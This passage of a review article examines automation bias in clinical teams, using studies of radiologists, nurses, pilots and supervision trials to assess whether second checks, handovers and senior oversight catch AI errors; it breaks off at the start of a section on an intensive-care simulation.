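# Supervision, handover and training as safeguards against overreliance on AI in clinical teams

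## What overreliance is and why a team might catch it

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. Some of it applies fixed rules, for example by warning a doctor who prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. Some uses a statistical model trained on past records or images. The newest kind uses large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can suggest diagnoses in ordinary prose. A recommendation is any output of these systems that bears on a patient's care, such as a diagnosis, a dose, a risk score, an alert or a summary. The absence of an alert counts too, because doctors who work with an alarm system tend to assume that a patient is safe when no alarm sounds.

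AI recommendations are sometimes wrong, and clinicians sometimes accept errors they could have caught. Much of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace searching for information and weighing it oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to studies of aviation.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two forms that overreliance usually takes. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the system advised it, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy for a harmless shadow that the software marked as suspicious. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Omission errors are hard to notice because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening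 readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the software missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The experimenters had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so these figures do not apply to an ordinary clinic.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also warns of automation complacency, in which people monitor a very reliable system poorly and so miss its few errors. The agency says time pressure and heavy workload make automation bias worse. That is a concern with tools that hospitals often buy to save clinicians effort.

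### Overreliance and reasonable trust

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation that the clinician could have recognised as wrong with the information and skill available. Suppose a doctor follows a dose calculator that has worked well for years, but the laboratory has swapped two blood samples and the dose harms the patient. If nothing in the record contradicted the dose, the doctor's trust was reasonable and the harm was bad luck. But if yesterday's kidney result was on the same screen and disagreed sharply with today's, a moment's attention would have given the doctor reason to question the dose, and accepting it would be overreliance, though the harm to the patient is the same.

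Nor does agreement with a wrong recommendation prove that anyone relied on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Chance decided whether the doctor saw the suggestions of an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In the remaining consultations the assistant produced its suggestions in the background, unseen. When a wrong suggestion was on display, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). But doctors also matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where they had never seen it. The cases were hard, and they misled doctor and software alike. After statistical adjustment the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence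 interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which leaves room for no effect at all. Anyone who simply counts agreements with wrong advice will therefore overstate overreliance. (One of the listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

Underreliance is the opposite fault: rejecting or ignoring a correct recommendation. According to an essay that Medical Economics summarised in August 2026, roughly 75% of studies find this distrust of algorithms, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Correct advice can help doctors. In the Spanish experiment, doctors with the assistant included the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors without it, after adjustment. However, the doctors without the assistant also could not look anything up.

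A safeguard that made clinicians suspicious of every output would lose such gains. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, calls the better aim trust calibration, which means matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation. A check by colleagues has to meet the same standard, so it matters how many correct recommendations they stop as well as how many wrong ones.

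### How often individuals follow wrong advice

The best-known demonstration comes from breast radiology. Radiologists sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into categories using a standard system called BI-RADS. The category guides what doctors do next, but it is not a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers attached a wrong category to 12 of the next 40.

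| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers performed almost alike when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Their mean score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for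 the very experienced.

The AI was simulated, but the radiologists believed that its suggestions came from a newly developed product, so the experiment measured their response to what they thought was machine advice. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The table compares cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice, so it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the same readers would have rated correctly on their own. The experiment establishes that radiologists at every level are susceptible, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

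*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, includes the unaided comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only 30 readings, but the result seems to conflict with the mammography table, where long experience reduced the damage without removing it. This matters for hospital teams because someone more experienced usually checks a junior doctor's work.

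Clinicians can also change a rating for good reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, asked the residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing attention to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and no clear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Rechecking the image after an AI prompt is good practice, but automation bias can take hold when clinicians become more confident without looking again, even if their written answer stays the same.

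Overreliance also occurs with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could choose to consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models. Half received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Blinded graders gave the physicians with unaltered advice a mean diagnostic reasoning score of 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). No group worked without advice, so this gap, like the one in the mammography experiment, reflects both the harm done by flawed advice and the loss of sound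 advice.

How a model presents its answer can greatly affect how often clinicians repeat its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4 and its errors left in. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a single suggested diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 31% of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. Among radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities, 80% gave the model's wrong first choice. But the step-by-step version raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice, so withholding the model would have led to fewer correct diagnoses.

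### Who is in the team and who answers for what

Policies on AI often call for a "human in the loop", a person who can intervene before a system's error does harm. In a hospital that person is usually the clinician at the screen, whom AHRQ calls the "final filter". The agency doubts the underlying assumption that people review AI output well and consistently. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies similarly note that recent studies cast doubt on whether human and machine reliably catch each other's mistakes. The experiments above support these doubts, but they are limited because each participant worked alone, while few hospital patients depend on one clinician.

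On a typical ward, a junior clinician (a doctor in training, called a resident or registrar) examines new patients, orders tests and covers most of the night. A senior clinician (the consultant or attending) reviews the junior's decisions and has final responsibility. Nurses spend the most time at the bedside and measure temperature, pulse and breathing. Pharmacists check prescriptions. Radiologists and laboratory staff report results, often without meeting the patient.

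Legal responsibility roughly follows these positions. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules in England and Wales. The NHS allocates a named responsible consultant to each admitted patient, but the junior doctor and the other professionals keep a share of liability suited to their role. When several specialties decide together, each practitioner may remain liable for the part in their own field. The courts judge care by what a reasonable body of practitioners in the same field would accept, a standard known as the *Bolam* test after a 1957 case. AI complicates this because, as Sánchez points out, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution,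 which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

Morgan and colleagues propose "team in the loop" as a more accurate description of oversight in such a setting. They take their method from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied institutions through their "rules in use", including the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and may never write down. On a ward, one such rule is that seniors question juniors. The junior doctor proposes a decision, and the senior asks what it is based on. The answers reveal the facts, the reasoning and any uncertainty, so the senior can examine each of them before accepting the decision.

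AI output fits poorly into this exchange between colleagues. A few questions often reveal why a colleague made a mistake, but an error caused by flawed data, or by a model that has lost accuracy as conditions changed, leaves fewer clues at the bedside. Clinicians who defer to the algorithm may also rule out options before anyone asks about them. Even without AI, a steep hierarchy, which researchers call the authority gradient, discourages juniors from volunteering opinions and even facts. Check-ins are short, and doctors often carry out decisions that someone else made. Morgan and colleagues draw mainly on existing literature and ask for more empirical research. They give a reason to study teams but do not measure how many errors teams stop.

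Kahn and colleagues reach a compatible view, drawing on driving, aviation and the military. They trace automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation around both, and observe that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The ward team is part of the organisation, which a hospital can change without rebuilding the software.

### The argument in six premises

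In an invented case, a nurse calls a junior doctor at 2 a.m. to see a patient with a fever. A score in the electronic record rates the patient at "low risk of sepsis". Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and delaying treatment is dangerous. The patient is breathing fast and the nurse has noted new confusion, both of which are warning signs. The junior doctor, with other patients waiting, accepts the score, prescribes something for the fever and orders no further tests. At 8 a.m. the junior doctor hands over to the day team and goes home. A senior doctor then sees each patient on the ward round and decides on their treatment.

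A false "low" is a realistic error. Sánchez reports on an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had started using before any outside evaluation. The model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes across 38,455 hospital stays. The junior doctor could not have learned this from one patient and isn't to blame for the model's record. Accepting the "low" still counts as overreliance because the doctor could have read the breathing rate and the nurse's note.

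The hope that the team will catch the error rests on six premises:

1. A clinician accepts a wrong recommendation.
2. A colleague later handles the same case.
3. That colleague has the information needed to see the error.
4. The colleague judges the case without leaning on the same output.
5. The colleague says that something is wrong.
6. The objection changes the patient's care in time.

The first premise describes the danger, and the other five must all hold for the team to remove it. In the night case, the senior doctor may start at the far end of the ward with patients who seem sicker. The handover may include the fever and the low score but omit the confusion. A colleague with all the facts may have lost the skill to interpret them through long reliance on software, an effect known as deskilling. The senior doctor may see "low risk" first in the record and examine the patient with that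 in mind. The nurse may suspect sepsis but hesitate to contradict two doctors. Or everyone may agree that the patient needs antibiotics, but only at 11 a.m., nine hours after the first chance to give them.

Hiding the score from the senior doctor would not ensure that the fourth premise holds, either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed in some cases to an AI system and in others to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent whichever source was named. A senior doctor who hears from a trusted colleague that "it isn't sepsis" can adopt the error without seeing the score that caused it.

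Once someone has accepted a wrong recommendation, a given colleague corrects it by this route only if all five remaining premises hold. The chance of that is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises holding. If each probability is 90%, the colleague corrects 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the errors. If each is 80%, the colleague corrects 33%. These inputs are made up, but whatever the true values are, the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If senior doctors judge independently of the score in only half of cases, even perfect handovers and nurses who are unafraid to speak up cannot raise the correction rate above half.

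A ward offers several chances to catch an error, since a nurse, a pharmacist and a senior doctor may all see the same patient. If each independently caught a third of errors, together they would catch about 70%. But people who read the same record are unlikely to be fully independent, and if all three start from the same assessment of "low risk of sepsis", they may well miss sepsis in the same patient. Researchers have tested whether a second person's judgement is separate enough to help, using pairs and flight crews.

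## When a second person's check adds protection

In an independent check, a second person makes a judgement without seeing the first person's conclusion or the software's recommendation. For example, a pharmacist works out a dose from the patient's weight and kidney function before opening the prescription, then compares the two doses. If they differ, somebody has to look again.

Hospitals also use two weaker arrangements that can look the same in the records. With a countersignature, a second person signs to authorise a decision or to confirm that a step took place. The signer becomes answerable but may not have worked anything out afresh. In a primed check, the second person examines the case already knowing the first answer, as when a nurse holds up a syringe and says "five millilitres, yes?" The second person can then easily see what they expect to see. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*,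 a 2026 review, warns that nurses' routine checks range from independent to primed, so a record of a completed check does not establish that two people thought separately.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of wrong recommendations. A second person, who is equally fallible, judges the same cases independently and can stop a recommendation by objecting. The second person accepts 40% of the wrong recommendations that the first let through, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all wrong recommendations reach the patient.

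If the second person can see that a colleague has already approved the recommendation, they have a reason to agree. If they then accept 80% of the errors that reach them, 32% of all errors reach the patient (0.4 × 0.8). If the first clinician also takes a little less care because they know someone will look again, and accepts 50% of errors instead of 40%, then 40% reach the patient (0.5 × 0.8), the same share as when one clinician checks alone.

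| Arrangement (invented figures) | First person accepts | Second person then accepts | Errors that reach the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician alone | 40% | – | 40% |
| Independent second check | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Second person sees the first approval | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Second person sees it, and the first relaxes | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Even 16% is optimistic, because two people who work separately can still make the same mistake. Suppose half of the wrong recommendations are easy to spot, and clinicians accept 20% of them, while the other half are hard, and clinicians accept 60%. The average is still 40%. But two independent checkers let through 4% of the easy errors and 36% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. The Spanish experiment described earlier contained such hard cases, and having colleagues check separately does not help with a case that misleads all of them.

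A second check also blocks some correct recommendations. If each person independently rejects 5% of them and one objection is enough to stop treatment, the pair will block almost 10% (1 − 0.95²).

Faith in double checks comes partly from engineering. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that if a component fails one time in ten, two independent components in parallel both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand. Unlike components, people know that a colleague is doing the same job and may therefore put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek and her co-authors cite a calculation by Sagan, who wrote about guards at nuclear sites. If each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three still does better than one person, but a larger crew does worse.

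### Two people monitoring one machine

Aviation researchers tested early on whether a second person reduces automation bias. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 two-person student crews. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Each pilot steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events, but it failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions during the session. The researchers told everyone that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who looked could catch every error. In the crews, the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring while also solving multiplication problems, which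 stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Crews did no better on either count than participants working alone. Another experiment in the NASA report indicates how much of the problem came from the aid. Eighty students worked alone on the same kind of task, some with the aid and some without. Those with it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. As in the medical experiments, the aid also helped, and students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

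Skitka and colleagues also varied what they told participants beforehand. Students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Students who were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them followed 2.59. None of these briefings reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect on either kind of error. The training probably reduced only commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people a moment to remember the warning, whereas a missing alert does not.

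The experiment does not show why the crews did no better because, as Cymek and colleagues point out, Skitka's team did not measure how closely each person monitored the system. The co-pilots may have loafed, or the multiplication may have left them too little attention for monitoring.

Cymek and colleagues counted how often people checked an automated system's diagnoses. They asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant, and one of the tasks was to compare the diagnoses with the raw data. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this task. Others believed they shared it with the person at the next workstation and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partition walls separated the workstations, and participants could not talk. Of 144 diagnoses over 48 minutes, participants working alone fully checked an average of 112, compared with 85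 for those who thought they had a partner.

Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, 13 more than a person working alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If each partner had checked as many diagnoses as a person working alone, and chosen them independently, the pair would have covered about 137. Loafing thus roughly halved the expected gain. As the session went on, solo participants checked slightly more and paired participants slightly less. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured effort but not the number of errors caught.

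*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured how many automation failures people caught when working alone or in pairs. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and two people caught more failures than one. An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people sharing the task reduced their effort less when they expected individual feedback.

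Keeping the two checkers separate is not enough by itself. The partners in the chemical-plant experiment could not influence each other's answers, but they still checked less because they knew they had a partner. To use individual feedback, a hospital would have to record each person's conclusion before they compared answers, because a joint signature does not show who missed an error and who never looked.

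### Checking after someone else

Most hospital checks happen one after another, which creates a further difficulty because the second person can see how good the first one is. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. When the second person could see that the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often. People in the second position then missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone. This is understandable, since a careful colleague leaves little to find and most extra checks turn up nothing. Reliable software makes people complacent in much the same way.

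*Lean back or lean in?* reports a similar experiment in which a robot was the first inspector. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with the defects already marked. The robot's marks were complete in the first three rounds but missed five defects in the fourth and last. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

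Each picture of a board was blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush. The researchers suspect that students working after the robot paid less attention to what they saw, although the experiment did not measure attention directly. If they are right, auditing how long a radiologist kept an image open would not show a hospital whether the check was careful.

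In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Accuracy was also higher when the task was to match two pieces of information than when it required analysis. Even an independent colleague may therefore find it harder to decide whether "low risk of sepsis" fits a confused patient who is breathing fast, which requires analysis, than to match a drug label to a prescription.

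### From simulators to wards

Clinicians would probably check more carefully than these volunteers because they have professional duties and a patient in front of them. Most of the volunteers were students, some of whom took part for course credit, and nobody could come to harm. A colleague who sees the patient hours later may also have new evidence, such as a blood result, which no second monitor in these simulations received. But professional experience does not fully prevent automation bias. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA in which the bias persisted among crews of trained pilots, although the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

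Other differences make checking harder on a ward. The gauges in Skitka's simulator were always right and easy to read at a glance, whereas fast breathing has many causes, and a colleague who notices it must still work out what it means. Laboratory experiments may also understate loafing, because participants know that someone is watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Linda Onnasch, Cymek's co-author on the robot experiment, says that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers in their own workplaces. The experiments are therefore better evidence that shared responsibility can weaken a check than of how much it weakens checks in a hospital.

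### Nurses' double-checks of medicines

Hospitals have long used second checks when giving medicines, and many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

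Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed a double-check for 93.5% of these, but only 36 doses (1%) had an independent one. For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

For these doses, double-checking had no clear association with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference and a lower number means fewer errors. The interval is wide enough to include both a worthwhile benefit and a modest increase in errors, partly because so few doses went without a double-check. The study is informative about primed checks, which the nurses were doing, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

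For another 1,577 doses, the policy left the choice to the nurses, who double-checked 416 of them. Errors were less likely in the double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less severe. The check itself may have helped, since nurses who choose to ask for one may have a particular doubt in mind, which gives the colleague something to look for. But the nurses who ask may also be more careful, and Westbrook and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they observed the nurses' choices and did not assign them.

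Simulation trials can assign nurses to check medication alone or with a second nurse. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses detected more planted errors than one, although pairs still missed many. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) tested independent checks, in which each nurse separately confirmed details such as the drug and the dose. These checks improved detection among experienced nurses but not among nurses early in their careers. The researchers conclude that independent checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule because of the inconsistent benefit, the time it takes and the risk of social loafing. Checking separately keeps one nurse's mistake from influencing the other, but the second nurse still needs the knowledge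 to recognise the error.

Double-checks are especially hard to do well in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers identified 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check, before the drug reached the simulated patient. The nurses caught none of them. In 14 cases, they checked the step that contained the error but did not recognise it.

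In their 2019 review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, agreeing that good studies are scarce but defending judicious use of independent checks. The two positions are compatible. A hospital has little reason to expect much from routine primed checks, but a few well-chosen independent checks may still be worthwhile.

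### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a teenager at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) medical centre received about 39 antibiotic tablets at once when the correct dose was one. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine there, built a book around the case and discussed it in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows* (2015). The electronic drug-ordering system involved had no AI, but the case is still useful because the same wrong order got past several people and machines in succession.

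The doctor meant to order one 160 mg tablet of Septra, an antibiotic the boy took regularly. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), an input error led the system to calculate 38½ tablets, or 6,160 mg. The system had alerts for such errors, but it gave so many, often about trivial issues, that clinicians regularly overrode them. The doctor reconfirmed the order and a pharmacist processed it. According to a passage of Wachter's account on Rough Type, a pharmacy robot then collected the tablets and sent them to the boy's floor.

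The last person in the chain was a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. Hours later he had a major seizure, but he recovered.

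The doctor, the pharmacist, the robot, the nurse and the barcode scanner did not check the order independently. If they had, and each had missed one such error in ten, all five would have missed it together only once in 100,000 times. The robot filled the order and the scanner compared the tablets with it, so both repeated the error, and neither could judge whether the order suited the boy. The doctor and the pharmacist worked from the same figure on a screen. The only separate judgement in this account was the nurse's feeling that the dose was too large, and she checked it against the system that contained the mistake.

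*The downsides of automating health care* (KevinMD, 2015) lists several contributing causes found by the hospital's own investigation, including an overly complex ordering program, a busy pharmacy prone to distractions, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, staff weary of alerts, and a culture that may have discouraged questioning authority or the computer. We cannot tell from a single disaster how often such chains fail, because the orders that pharmacists correct every day are rarely written about. Clinical AI could create the same weakness if a wrong risk score is copied into a summary, a task list and a handover note, because a colleague who sees it in all three may take the repetition for confirmation.

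### What an unaided first judgement costs

Some evidence favours clinicians considering the AI's recommendation alongside their own assessment, although always forming their own view first could protect them if seeing an answer weakens a check. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. A clinician and an AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

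This finding concerns one clinician and a machine, whereas the nurse and pilot studies concern two people. "Sequential" can also mean that the AI goes first, in which case nobody makes an unaided judgement. More basically, the meta-analysis and the studies of automation bias can both be right because overall performance includes all the cases in which the advice was good.

As an invented example, suppose that an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Clinicians who see its answer from the start get 95% of those 90 cases right, but only 40% of the ten in which it is wrong, for a total of 89.5 correct answers. Clinicians who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's are slower to change their minds. They get 88% right when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong, for a total of 85.2. Showing the answer early therefore produces about four more correct decisions per 100 cases, even though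 clinicians miss six of the ten AI errors instead of four. At these rates, judging first gives more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about 26% of cases. That threshold is lower where missing an AI error does far more harm than rejecting correct advice, as it can in sepsis.

Real values for such a calculation are hard to find. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, finds that most report benefits from combining clinicians and AI, but that they usually measure short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

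Unaided judgement also takes time. In the children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues observed, a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. In the 2026 simulation trial, independent checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines. Qian cites a randomised study of screening patients for cancer trials in which people working with AI matched the accuracy of manual chart review in substantially less time. Requiring a full manual review first would use up most of that saving. Treatment may also have to wait while staff look for a second person.

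These drawbacks are a reason to reserve independent checks for decisions where an error would be dangerous and a colleague has the skill to find it. One clinician can use the AI from the start while another judges the case without it. The second clinician need not repeat the whole assessment. In the sepsis case, a second doctor could read the breathing rate and the nurse's note about confusion, then write down whether sepsis seems likely before opening the score.

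## Supervision of clinicians who use AI

The supervising senior is often the second person to judge a junior doctor's decision. But supervision is rarely an independent check, because the senior usually learns about the patient from the junior, who reports the findings and the conclusion together.

Clinical supervision consists of monitoring, guidance and feedback, and it serves both the junior clinician's education and the patient's safety. The part that directly affects patient care takes four forms: routine oversight, responsive oversight, direct care and backstage oversight. Each gives the senior clinician a different view of an AI system's recommendations.

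### Four forms of oversight

Routine oversight happens at set times, such as the daily ward round or an agreed case discussion. The junior presents the patient, and the senior asks questions and confirms or adjusts the plan. The senior hears only the parts of the AI's recommendation that the junior mentions. In the night case, a junior who reports "fever, low risk of sepsis, comfortable" has presented the software's rating as if it were a finding. The senior can still catch a commission error if the plan conflicts with something in the presentation, such as a dose too high for the kidney result the junior read out. Omission errors are harder to catch, since neither doctor has a reason to bring up a test that nobody ordered.

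Responsive oversight begins when something worries the senior, for example when the junior asks for help, the patient gets worse, a nurse or relative speaks up, or the junior's account is inconsistent. The senior then goes to the bedside, repeats the examination and reads the results, and can judge the recommendation against that evidence. A senior who did this in the night case would probably notice the fast breathing and the confusion. But the false "low" can also prevent responsive oversight from starting, because a junior has little reason to wake a senior about a patient who seems to be at low risk.

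In direct care, the senior takes over a patient whose problem exceeds the junior's competence. The senior sees the AI's recommendation first-hand and can catch errors that only an experienced doctor would recognise. But the senior is then using the software alone, and wrong suggestions swayed even the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment.

Backstage oversight takes place without the junior's knowledge. A senior may look up every patient's blood results on a computer, or examine patients after the night doctor has gone home. The senior can read the raw results before opening the score, which makes the check independent. Because the senior looks at all the patients, not only those the junior raises, backstage oversight can catch omission errors. It also gives juniors no reason to relax, at least until they guess that it is happening. However, juniors don't learn from corrections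 they never hear about.

Logs of AI use could show seniors what a junior asked and what the system answered, which they can't learn from a blood result. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that supervisors periodically read learners' logs and that training programmes audit AI use across whole groups of learners. But the patient has usually had the treatment by the time a supervisor reads the log, so the review mostly benefits later patients.

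### More supervision on ward rounds

If juniors accept wrong recommendations, an obvious remedy is to have seniors present more of the time. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) tested closer supervision but did not look at AI. Over nine months at a large academic hospital, 22 senior doctors each worked under two arrangements in random order. Under the closer arrangement, the senior joined the juniors' morning rounds on patients already in the hospital. Under the standard one, the senior directly supervised the juniors only for new admissions and discussed the other patients with them later in the day, according to PSNet's 2019 summary of the trial.

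In a trial analysis of 1,259 patients, Finn and colleagues counted 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 with standard supervision. That is 15% fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.21), so it remains unclear whether closer supervision prevents a worthwhile number of errors. Juniors could ask seniors for help under both arrangements, so the trial compared different amounts of routine oversight.

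The researchers also timed 161 rounds. The teams spent an average of 202 minutes discussing established patients whether or not the senior was there, but the interns, the most junior doctors, spoke for 55 minutes when the senior joined and 64 minutes when the senior stayed away. A senior learns how a junior reached a decision mainly by listening, so a senior who talks for most of the round may learn less about the junior's reasoning. Among the more experienced residents, 97% felt autonomous when the senior was absent, compared with 58% when the senior was present. Finn and colleagues did not measure whether residents who felt less autonomous also prepared less carefully, as the experiments on social loafing might suggest.

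Senior doctors rated the quality of care higher when they took part in the rounds. The error counts do not clearly support their impression, so hospitals have reason not to judge supervision by how safe it feels to the supervisor. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, cautions that the trial took place at a single centre whose training programme emphasises residents' autonomy. Closer supervision might achieve more where juniors start with less experience of working alone.

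### When doctors ask for senior help

Responsive oversight depends on someone noticing a problem. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors ask for help when an AI system gives dangerous advice. They brought 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, into a mock ward at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin to examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse.

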